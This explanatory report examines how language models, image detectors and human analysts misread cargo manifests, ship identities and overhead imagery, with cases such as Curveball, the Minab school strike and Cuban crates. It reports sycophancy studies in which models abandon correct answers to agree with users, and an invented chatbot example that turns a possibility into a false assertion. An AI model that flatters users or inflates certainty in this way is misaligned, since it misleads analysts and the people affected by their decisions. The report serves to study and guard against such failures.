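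*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorted 59 expert-confirmed hallucinations in answers about heart treatment. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42.4 per cent, errors in the logic or strength of a recommendation 23.7 per cent, and invented attributions 10.2 per cent. If errors with cargo documents follow a similar pattern, an analyst should worry more about a model changing a number from a real document, such as 60 hertz to 600, than about it inventing a document.

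### Tests on customs codes

The published tests closest to reading a manifest measure how well models assign customs codes to descriptions of goods. Some also cover the digits that countries add to the six-digit international code.

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used 632 product listings from a large shopping platform. Two specialists coded each product, and a senior one settled disagreements. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) used US customs rulings on product codes, with 200 held back for the test and about 18,000 others used to train a version of Meta's Llama model. Zhang and colleagues ran their staged system on the *HSCodeComp* listings.

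| Test | System | Six digits correct | Ten digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HSCodeComp* | GPT-5 alone, with product images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| *HSCodeComp* | GPT-5 with web search and other tools, and images | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| *HSCodeComp* | Zhang and colleagues' system, using Qwen3.6-plus | 64.2% | – |
| *HSCodeComp* | Human experts | – | 95.0% |
| *ATLAS* | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
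| *ATLAS* | Llama model trained on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |

Tools helped GPT-5 a lot with the national digits of a customs code, which a model can look up, but hardly at all with the international ones. Even on just the six international digits, all of these systems got more than a third of the products wrong. Most of the results are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

The tests are imperfect. Zhang and colleagues checked the 226 products where their system disagreed with the *HSCodeComp* answers, and concluded that a fair number of the official answers might be wrong. If so, their system's true accuracy is somewhat higher. In *ATLAS*, a smaller language model wrote each product description from a ruling that already contained the answer, so the descriptions may include details that a trader would have left out, which could make the test easier. But traders tend to ask for rulings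 on products that are hard to classify, which could make it harder. Yuvraj and Devarakonda work for Flexify.AI, a company with a tariff classification product.

Zhang and colleagues explain why fluent models fail at assigning tariff codes. A code depends on things such as a product's material, form and function, and whether it is a part or a whole machine, and the tariff has rules about which of these takes priority. Plastic filament for a 3D printer belongs under a heading for plastic in that form, but a model may classify it by the type of plastic and cite a real rule in support. Models also make up codes that look valid. Giving a system written rules doesn't always help. When Yang and colleagues added experts' decision rules, their best system's accuracy on ten-digit codes fell from 46.8 to 43.8 per cent.

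There doesn't seem to be a comparable public test for export-control categories. The customs results are a poor substitute, because a customs code mostly depends on what kind of product something is, while an export-control entry often depends on how well the product performs. A model could correctly put forty frequency converters under subheading 8504.40, static converters, without establishing whether they reach 600 hertz.

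### What a short description leaves out

Even these tests give the model more information than a manifest usually does. Each *HSCodeComp* entry includes a title, a list of attributes, the shop's category, a price, a web address and a photograph. Adding the photograph raised the best system's ten-digit accuracy from 42.7 to 46.8 per cent, because it showed materials and surfaces that the text didn't mention.

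*An Ensemble-based approach for assigning text to correct Harmonized system code* (2022) gives two examples of real shipping text. One is "package stc conical roller bearings", where "stc" stands for "said to contain". A tool that ignores "stc" records the shipper's claim as fact. The other begins "pallet sodium trifluoroacetate", which is a chemical, and continues with garbled weights and reference numbers. The original record listed it under chapter 84, which covers machinery.

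A better reader can fix a mistake like the one with the chemical, because the name is in the text, but no reader can recover what the shipper left out. Suppose a hundred shipments are all described as "frequency converters", and three of them contain controlled models. A specialist who sees only those two words can't pick out the three any better than a chatbot can. The specialist's advantage is knowing that the description isn't enough and to ask for the model number.

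### Leading questions and sycophancy

An analyst who suspects a weapons shipment will probably ask about weapons. The wording of the question can distort the answer before the model writes anything, because a question containing the word "nuclear" is more likely to retrieve a control list than a catalogue of pumps.

Models also tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured it in three small models from 2024, using multiple-choice exam questions. To rule out lucky guesses, the experiment kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were reordered. The model then saw each question again with a user's wrong opinion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in response to at least one such opinion on 32.8 per cent of the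 questions.

Disagreeing with a model without giving any reason changed 38.6 per cent of Llama's answers, 10.7 per cent of Mistral-7B's and 0.8 per cent of those from Google's Gemma-2-9B. Larger, newer models may behave differently.

Comparisons of sycophancy between models need some care. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that the results of one sycophancy test depend on details of its wording, such as whether an instruction comes with the original question or with the user's later objection. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a changed answer depends both on how much the user's view influences the model and on how firmly the model held its original answer. A model has much weaker grounds for an answer about a two-word cargo description than for an answer about an exam fact, so the same hint might have more effect on the cargo answer,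 though these experiments didn't test that.

The cause of this tendency to agree with the user is also disputed. The usual explanation is that human raters prefer agreeable answers, and developers train models on those ratings. But *Locating Sycophancy* cites evidence from one family of models that the tendency appears early in pretraining, before anyone has rated an answer. If so, changing how people rate answers may not be enough to remove it.

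These experiments tested stated opinions rather than questions such as "Could this be for a nuclear programme?" *SWAY* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when the user made a statement than when the user asked a question, and higher still in the first person. "I think this is for a nuclear programme" would therefore probably produce more sycophancy than the question. In The Cipher Brief, three intelligence veterans recommend questions that invite the opposite view, such as what a sceptic would weigh against a conclusion.

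### An invented example: forty frequency converters

Suppose a manifest contains the line "frequency converters, 40 units" and nothing else about those goods. The line, questions and answers in this example are invented.

An analyst first asks the chatbot what the line declares. It answers that the shipment is forty devices that change the frequency of an electricity supply, and that factories often use them to control the speed of motors in pumps, fans and machine tools. It adds that the line doesn't give the output frequency, the manufacturer or the end-user, so the analyst knows what to look for next. Everything in this answer comes from the line or from general knowledge.

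A second analyst gives the chatbot the same line but asks, "Could this be for a nuclear programme?" The chatbot answers, "Yes, frequency converters can drive gas centrifuges, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls them. A shipment of 40 would be consistent with buying for an enrichment programme."

Most of the answer is defensible. The "yes" is correct because the analyst asked only about possibility. The second sentence is too broad, since the list covers only converters that meet its conditions for power, frequency and precision. The third is true but almost useless, because forty units would equally fit a new waterworks. The analyst didn't ask about civilian uses, and the answer doesn't mention any.

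The analyst then asks the chatbot to turn this into a line for a report. It writes: "The vessel is carrying 40 controlled frequency converters for use in uranium enrichment." Possibility has now turned into assertion, in more than one place:

| Words in the draft | What the evidence supports | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "is carrying 40" | The shipper declared 40 units | A declaration became a fact |
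| "controlled" | Some frequency converters are on the control list | "Some" became "these" |
| "for use in uranium enrichment" | Some frequency converters can drive centrifuges | A possible use became the buyer's purpose |

The last change is the most harmful because it turns a description of a type of product ("can drive centrifuges") into a claim about what a particular buyer intends ("for use in uranium enrichment"). The manifest line doesn't even name the buyer. The chatbot received no new information between the two versions, only a request for a sentence in the style of a report, where "could be" tends to look like padding.

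## How wrong, old and repeated records enter an analysis

A chatbot can summarise a manifest accurately and still mislead an analyst if the manifest belongs to a different ship. Checking each sentence against its source won't catch errors like this, because they come from combining records.

### Attaching a record to the right ship

Suppose an intercepted call mentions centrifuge parts aboard the "Golden Star". Several ships can have that name at once, and owners often rename ships when they sell them. If the speakers were Chinese, one linguist may have translated the name as "Golden Star" and another may have spelled it by sound as "Jin Xing".

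Identity numbers are more reliable than names. A ship's nine-digit radio number begins with a code for its flag country, so it changes when the ship changes flag. The IMO number doesn't change, and the last of its seven digits helps to expose typing errors. That digit is the last digit of the total when the first six digits are multiplied by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively and the results are added up. For a number beginning 912345, the total is 113, so the seventh digit must be 3. Checking the seventh digit catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits and most single wrong digits.

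It doesn't catch a ship using another ship's number. In 2025 Bloomberg described "zombie" tankers that had taken the identities of scrapped vessels. One of them reached Malaysian waters from Venezuela as the Varada, a ship that breakers in Bangladesh had demolished in 2017. A search for such a number returns real records, but they belong to the scrapped ship.

An analyst can test a match against the ship's track. If two broadcasts six hours apart put a ship in places 300 nautical miles apart, it would have had to average 50 knots, about twice the speed of a fast container ship. Either a position is false or two ships are using one identity. A satellite photograph can also show whether the ship has the length and deck layout listed in the register.

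Companies are harder to match than ships because a bill of lading often gives only a company's name and address, not its registration number. Chinese company names written with different characters can look identical in Latin letters, and hundreds of firms may share one registration agent's address.

Matching on names alone can cast false suspicion on many people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, a credit agency had compared customers with a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals, using only first and last names. The class action covered 8,185 people whom the agency had wrongly flagged as potential matches. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, couldn't buy a car in his own name because the dealer saw the alert. Comparing dates of birth would have cleared many such people. For a freight consignee, the equivalent check is to compare registration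 numbers or directors' names.

A language model that summarises a folder may merge two companies with similar names. The summary can then say "The consignee previously bought from a sanctioned supplier" when the record is about the other company. The analyst may not realise that the sentence depends on the model having matched the two names.

### False and jammed positions

A ship's AIS transmitter normally gets its position from a satellite navigation receiver. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the ship may broadcast no position or a wrong one. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. Both can happen without any wrongdoing by the crew.

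During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime analytics company Windward counted roughly 970 ships a day with disrupted navigation signals in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. The Front Eagle, a tanker in the area carrying Iraqi oil, broadcast a position on land in Iran on 15 June, two days before it collided with another tanker. A program searching for ships with reported positions inside Iran would have flagged it, and a summary could easily have described this as a visit to an Iranian port.

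Some crews broadcast false positions to hide what they are doing. The tanker Skipper, which US forces seized in December 2025, had broadcast positions off Guyana while satellite images showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal. An analyst can often distinguish this kind of deception from jamming by looking at nearby ships. Jamming tends to affect many ships in an area at once, and may show them all at the same impossible position. A single ship is more suspicious if its track looks smooth and plausible but photographs contradict it. But a crew can also use jamming as cover, so this comparison can't prove that a ship has nothing to hide.

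Even accurate position records can bring suspicion on the wrong ship. In January 2025, after damage to an undersea cable between Latvia and Sweden, Norwegian police stopped the cargo ship Silver Dania at Latvia's request. They searched it, questioned the crew, found nothing to link it to the damage and let it go. A ship's position can show that it had the opportunity to do something, but other ships nearby usually did too.

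### One source counted twice

Two reports that agree are more convincing than one, provided they are independent. If both come from the same source, the second adds nothing.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 suspected ships carry controlled goods. An informant correctly accuses 80 of those 100, but also accuses 180 of the 900 innocent ships. Only 80 of his 260 accusations, or 31 per cent, are therefore right.

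If a second, equally reliable informant gathers his information independently, he accuses 64 of the 80 guilty ships that the first man named and 36 of the 180 innocent ones. Of the 100 ships that both accuse, 64 per cent are guilty. If he only repeats what the first man told him, he accuses the same 260 ships, and the share that are guilty stays at 31 per cent.

| Reports accusing a ship | Chance it is guilty, if the reports are independent | Chance it is guilty, if they share one source |
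|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 31% |
| Two | 64% | 31% |
| Three | 88% | 31% |

This calculation applies Bayes' rule by counting cases. An analyst who mistakes three copies of one record for three independent sources will be nearly 90 per cent sure of a claim that is probably false.

Reports can also be partly independent. If two linguists translate the same recording and agree, a mistranslation becomes less likely, but the speaker may still have been boasting.

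The best-known case of reliance on one source is that of "Curveball", the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on summaries of his interviews but gave American officers almost no access to him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued almost 100 reports based on what he said.

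In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the laboratories and cited four human sources. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that "virtually all" of the American information on them had come from Curveball, who had made it up. Another of the four was an Iraqi defector whom the DIA had labelled a fabricator in May 2002. His claims stayed in use because the warning never reached everyone who relied on them.

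American analysts also had evidence against Curveball's story. Satellite photographs of one site showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. The analysts supposed the wall might be temporary or a deception. Because so many reports seemed to agree, they found it easier to explain away the photographs than to doubt the reports. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

Circular reporting, in the strict sense, occurs when the people who first reported a claim hear it back from others and mistake it for confirmation. Cargo records can easily create a similar problem because most of them repeat the shipper's description. A chatbot that searches a bill of lading, a manifest, a customs entry, a commercial trade database and an analyst's report based on any of them can find five passages that agree, even though only the shipper looked at the goods.

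Software can also make copies harder to recognise. Two reports with the same odd phrase or spelling mistake probably share an origin, but a language model that rewrites them in a standard style removes that clue. A finished report that later proves false can also become a source if it stays in an archive that a chatbot searches. The published accounts of the 2026 Chinese ship report don't mention whether the military withdrew every copy.

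### The school in Minab

Old records are hard to spot because they usually look the same as current ones. A register may still name a company's owner from before a sale, and a summary that repeats that name will match the register when someone checks it.

The gravest recent example is an American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The military's record misidentified the building. The case did not involve cargo, and none of the main accounts blames a chatbot that misread a document.

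The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A CNN report carried by KEYT, a local American broadcaster, cites a higher toll from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 adults.

The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by 2015, separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carried the Washington Post's reporting. Air Force Times noted that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

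American target records still described the school's location as a military site. The DIA keeps a database of potential targets that gives each location a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's source thought the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. A congressional watchdog said in 2020 that it could not meet current needs, and its replacement is years late.

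An analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded remarks about the site in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other reviews of the building followed over the next few years, but nobody corrected the entry. In July 2026, Senator Tim Kaine complained to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern (Kaine, 2026).

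Those reviews may have made the entry look more reliable than it was. If every reviewer started from the same old description and photographs, the later reviews added little. The New York Times found that targeting staff were using seven-year-old images, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### From the old record to the strike

The war plan left little time to find such mistakes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the preceding weeks. Analysts could not update all the records before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which cites CNN's sources. When the United States set out in 2017 to update several thousand outdated target records for North Korea, updating the critical ones took more than a year.

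Some of the checks that might have caught the error were optional. A commander can order "target vetting", in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting before the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether the review included the optional vetting.

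Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't review the site either. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one and decided not to involve the team in planning. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that such reviews had become routine in recent years, though it is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

Amnesty International UK found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. A wrong entry on a target list explains this much better than a stray missile does.

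Accounts differ on what American intelligence believed the building to be. The Los Angeles Times says it was classified as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. One source told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was on record as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. UN investigators concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, the outdated record is only part of the explanation, and a recent tip may also have contributed.

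### The dispute over AI's part

Much of the argument concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance during planning for the war.

An analyst's note identified one of the military's targets as a school, but the note was in a tool with no link to the target database, and there is no public evidence that Maven had access to it. The Decoder reported in its headline that the military chose thousands of targets with AI but missed the note, which could give the impression that the AI overlooked a warning.

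Albergotti (2026) takes the opposite view in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. He argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school.

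Albergotti is probably right about the source of the false classification. The building's change of use went unrecorded for years before the war, and a former senior defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Albergotti's claim about what AI would have done is weaker. Software can search the internet for every target, but only if somebody sets it up to. Centcom was also using Maven, and the strike still went ahead.

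He was also writing in March, six months before officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described AI's role to the Los Angeles Times. They said that staff had entered the school into Maven with its old classification, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

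Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, it added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the check some staff were counting on had been missing or inadequate, though it doesn't prove that Maven had malfunctioned.

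These accounts are compatible. People left a false entry in the database, and other people then trusted software to catch errors it apparently wasn't designed to catch. AI seems to have helped the false record reach a strike list quickly and with less scrutiny, though on present evidence it did not create the record.

### What investigators have found

The Pentagon has not published any findings on the Iran school strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. The full report has been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

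On 17 September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out an indiscriminate attack that amounted to a war crime. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target reckless rather than negligent, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was to blame.

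Press reports about the strike also repeat one another. The claim that Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven appears in more than one newspaper, but it seems to rest on one set of unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Both Los Angeles Times articles appear to be Bloomberg's reporting, The Decoder summarises one of them, and The Straits Times credits Bloomberg for the finding that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Air Force Times says that Semafor's sources "confirmed" the assessment of a Ukrainian drone maker, who had no inside knowledge of the strike. By contrast, several news organisations have separately reported that the target data was out of date.

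## How image-recognition systems misidentify weapons and containers

Satellite images showed the wall between the Minab school and the naval base more than ten years before the strike, but they were no help until someone examined them. Satellites and drones now take far more pictures than analysts can look at, so military services use software to search them for ships, vehicles, aircraft and weapons. The software makes mistakes of its own and, like human analysts, can't tell from a picture what is inside a closed box.

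### Boxes, labels and scores

The most common tool for this work is an object detector, a neural network that finds a fixed set of object types. Developers train it on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labeled it, for example, as a "cargo ship" or "missile launcher". Training adjusts the network until its boxes and labels match the human ones as closely as possible.

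A satellite image can be tens of thousands of pixels wide, so the software usually cuts it into overlapping tiles. A neural network converts each tile into numbers that represent edges, textures and shapes. It uses these numbers to calculate many candidate boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. Several boxes often surround the same object, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

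Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the software raises an alarm only for boxes that score above it. That choice affects both precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds.

In this invented example, a set of test images contains 100 missile launchers:

| Threshold | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
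| 0.3 | 180 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% |

An analyst who will check every alarm by eye might choose a threshold of 0.3, because missing a launcher is worse than looking at an empty field. A commander who might act on a single alarm needs far fewer than half of them to be false. Launchers are also much rarer in a real search than in a test set, so precision would be lower at every threshold.

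The table can also be used to check the detector's calibration, or how closely its scores match its results. Of the 80 alarms that scored between 0.3 and 0.6, 15 (19 per cent) were correct, compared with 30 of the 50 between 0.6 and 0.9 and 45 of the 50 above 0.9. If the average scores in the three bands were 0.45, 0.75 and 0.95, the detector was overconfident by 26, 15 and 5 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its number of alarms gives an average of 17 points, which researchers call the expected calibration error. Developers can reduce this error by rescaling the scores against labelled images, but the correction may fail on images of a different kind.

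Testers usually count a detection as correct if the area where the detector's box and the human's box overlap is at least half of the total area the two cover. This rule is strict for thin objects. A shipping container is about 2.4 metres wide, so if the detector's box is the right size but sits one metre to the side, the overlap is 1.4 ÷ 3.4, or 0.41, of the total area. The detection is counted as a mistake, although an analyst could easily tell which container it referred to.

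### What the outside of a box can show

Neither cameras nor radar satellites can show what is inside a closed steel container. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, but the container's steel walls reflect the microwaves.

Analysts infer cargo from the size and shape of its crate, how it is handled and where it is. A crate may be the right size for an aircraft fuselage, soldiers may guard it or unload it only at night, or it may sit on a pier that a navy uses for ammunition. Identifying cargo by its crate is called cratology, and its best-known success came in Cuba in 1962.

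That summer the Soviet Union began a large, secret shipment of weapons to the island, some of them too big to go below deck. Interpreters at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in Washington identified MiG-21 fighters and Komar missile boats by their crates, which they knew from earlier aerial and satellite pictures, according to Defense Media Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis Anniversary*. For one briefing, they laid an image of a Komar boat over the photograph of a crate to show that the boat would fit. The overlay appears in *The CIA's Eyeballs* (2022) from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

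On 28 September a US Navy patrol plane photographed the Soviet freighter Kasimov with ten large crates on its deck. The pictures reached headquarters on 10 October. *Cratology* (Lewis, 2006) quotes the CIA analyst Thaxter Goodell, who wrote that the crates "could only be for IL-28 bombers", jets that could carry nuclear bombs.

The interpreters had good reason to be confident. According to a 1962 CIA document published by the National Security Archive (2022), each dismantled IL-28 travelled in five crates, with the fuselage in one 60-foot crate, the wings in two 40-foot crates and the engines in two 30-foot crates. Few other cargoes would need that set of crates. None of the five would fit in a standard 40-foot shipping container, but a frequency converter would, as would many harmless goods.

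American sailors saw the bombers in December, when the Soviet Union shipped them home. A US warship followed the freighter Okhotsk, which was carrying twelve of them, and asked its captain to open the boxes for photographs. He agreed, according to a Soviet report in the Wilson Center's digital archive.

### What the crates didn't reveal

The same interpreters did not see the nuclear missiles on their way to Cuba. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes how Soviet crews hid these and other specialised equipment in the holds and covered the top decks with cars, tractors and harvesters. They boarded up some of the military equipment on deck with planks to make it look like part of the ship, and put metal sheets around crated hardware to defeat infrared photography. When the Poltava carried missiles in September, only cargo trucks were visible. Some American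 experts suspected there were missiles in its hold, but only because the Soviet Union tended to deliver them on ships with such large hatches.

The United States first confirmed the missiles on 14 October, when a U-2 spy plane photographed a launch site near San Cristobal. Goodell gave the crate pictures part of the credit for that flight, but he seems to have given them too much. According to a CIA memorandum from November 1962, also in the National Security Archive, analysts had already marked the San Cristobal area as a suspected missile site and asked for photographs of it by about 1 October, more than a week before the crate pictures arrived. Agents and refugees had seen equipment moving there from the ports.

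The nuclear warheads were even harder to find. According to the document that lists the crate sizes, analysts had identified no nuclear weapons in Cuba, though some might be in a place they hadn't located. Hansen writes that the first warheads had landed on 4 October, weeks earlier. Failing to find an object is weak evidence that it is absent if it would have been out of sight anyway, whether an analyst or an automated detector did the search.

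Cratology later produced a false alarm about weapons cargo. In autumn 1984, American satellites photographed a Soviet freighter, the Bakuriani, at a Black Sea port, with crates of a type known to have held MiG-21 fighters on the quay beside it. Cloud then covered the port. When it cleared, the ship and the crates were gone, and analysts inferred that the crates might be aboard, according to the press column *Beat the Devil*. Analysts grew more suspicious when the ship sailed for Nicaragua around Cape Horn instead of through the Panama Canal, where officials could have inspected its cargo.

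The United States had warned that it would not accept MiGs in Nicaragua. On the day of the presidential election, someone in the government leaked the suspicion that a ship was carrying them there, which Time's *Nicaragua* said was based on "sketchy and unconfirmed" satellite information. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more careful. Asked on ABC's *Good Morning America* whether the government knew what the cargo was, he said no, and explained that the crates had been beside the ship and then weren't there.

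The Bakuriani was carrying military helicopters, not MiGs, so the analysts correctly suspected weapons but misidentified the type. They may well have identified the crates on the quay correctly, but they misjudged what happened to the crates while cloud hid the port. A better detector would not have prevented that mistake.

Plainer reporting helps with this. In June 1963 the photographic centre examined six crude wooden structures on another Soviet ship bound for Cuba. Its report, *Deck Cargo Aboard the Soviet Merchant Ship* (NPIC, 1963), gives their approximate dimensions and describes them only as "presumably covering deck cargo". This wording lets readers form a theory about the contents without mistaking it for something in the photograph.

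### Where detectors go wrong

Resolution sets the first limit on what a system can identify. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a 40-foot container is about 41 pixels long and 8 wide. At 3 metres per pixel it is a smudge about four pixels long, and at 10 metres it covers less than a third of a pixel. Software can sharpen a blurred image, but the extra detail is a guess based on other images.

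Weather can hide an object or change its outline. Snow covers the edges of a vehicle, and a low sun gives it a long shadow that the network may treat as part of the vehicle. Cloud was the main reason a satellite mission failed to get useful pictures of Cuba between 29 September and 2 October 1962, according to the National Security Archive's memorandum. An analyst can see that a photograph is unusable, but a detector may return no boxes for a cloudy tile, as it does for an empty quay, so the software needs a separate check for cloud.

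Look-alikes cause some of the most confident errors, because a detector can only assign labels from its own list. In one common design, the network gives each label a score, and a formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The share for a label with score *z* is e^*z* divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the labels. Suppose the list contains only "missile canister", "lorry" and "container", and a picture shows a section of wind-turbine tower on a trailer. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the share for "missile canister" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94 per cent. This means only that the tower looks much more like a missile canister than like a lorry or a container. Developers can add a "none of these" category, but it works best for the kinds of object they thought to include.

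Systems that use other sensors can also misclassify an unfamiliar object by fitting it into an existing category. During the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence system, which used radar tracks instead of pictures, classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew fired and killed both men in the jet. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an RAF inquiry that found several causes, including how the system classified targets, the rules for firing, and the jet's failure to broadcast its identity.

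Opponents can cause errors deliberately. Ukraine has built wooden copies of rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles, and a detector that correctly recognises the shape will raise a false alarm for each one. Disguise can also prevent detection. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models had trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres laid across its wings. An analyst would probably find the tyres odd and still see an aircraft, but a network's training images may not have included that combination of shapes.

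### The Air Force missile detector

The viewing angle matters because a network learns what an object looks like from the particular directions shown in its training images. Seen from the side, a missile on its launcher looks like a long tube above a row of wheels, but from directly overhead the wheels are hidden and it looks like a narrow rectangle that could be a pipe or a trailer.

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that failed when its sensor data changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson called the program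 "confidently wrong" because it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore about 65 percentage points, compared with 17 for the invented detector. Raising the threshold can remove many low-scoring false alarms, but it would have done little here because the wrong answers apparently scored as high as the right ones had.

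Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The program had no examples of the new view, which explains its low accuracy well. Its high confidence is a separate problem, because users could not tell from its output that the images were unlike anything it had trained on. Engineers can add a check for unfamiliar images, though such checks also make mistakes.

The story is reliably attributed to a named general, but it isn't a published experiment. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change made the system less accurate. It's also unclear how many images the Air Force used, or whether "right 25 per cent of the time" refers to precision, recall or something else.

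No technical report on the test appears to have come out since. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) only summarised the Defense One article. Military Times repeated the figures in 2026 and said the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test. The program is also several years old, so the test is better evidence of how detectors can fail than of how often current ones do.

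### Project Maven and human analysts

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven.

The comparison suggests that people were then clearly better at the task. But if both figures are recall, they show only that Maven missed about 40 of every 100 objects and the analysts missed 16. They don't show how often each reported a weapon that wasn't there, which matters more for a false cargo report. An analyst who finds 84 of 100 tanks could still raise more false alarms than a detector that finds 60, or far fewer.

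The percentages also don't measure speed. A detector that finds 60 per cent of the objects in a million images may find more than a team of people who have time for only a thousand images. But people must still check its alarms and reject the false ones, and the published figures don't show how well Maven and the analysts performed together.

Maven has since spread to every US military command, according to The Wire China's interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the project in 2026. In the interview, Manson discussed Maven's move from desert wars to the South China Sea. A review of her book in Lawfare cites reports that Maven supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026.

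No newer comparison with human analysts seems to be public. The 2024 figure may be too low for today's Maven, since image recognition has improved. It may also be too high for some places where the military now uses Maven, because a model trained on desert scenes may do worse over water, forest or a crowded port.

### Models that describe pictures in prose

Many chatbots now accept images as well as text. They run on a vision-language model, which divides a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses these numbers along with the user's question to predict the words of an answer.

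This makes the model more flexible than a detector. An analyst can ask whether any lorries on a quay have unusually long trailers, even if the developers never created a label for them. But like other language models, it tends to continue its text with whatever is likely. Missile launchers usually carry missiles, so a sentence that mentions a launcher may go on to mention missiles that aren't in the picture.

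General-purpose models have done poorly on overhead images. *GEOBench-VLM* (Danish et al., 2025) tested them with more than 10,000 manually checked questions on scene recognition, counting, locating objects and telling similar objects apart. The best model answered 41.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about twice the rate expected from random guessing. The models dated from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better.

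Radar images are harder for image-recognition systems because they look very different from the photographs found online. Metal corners appear bright, smooth ground appears black, and tall objects seem to lean towards the sensor. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) compares several radar-image test sets, including SARChat-Bench-2M, which contains about two million samples. The paper reports that general-purpose models score close to zero on radar tasks other than counting unless developers train them further on radar data. Suitable processing of the images beforehand also helped.

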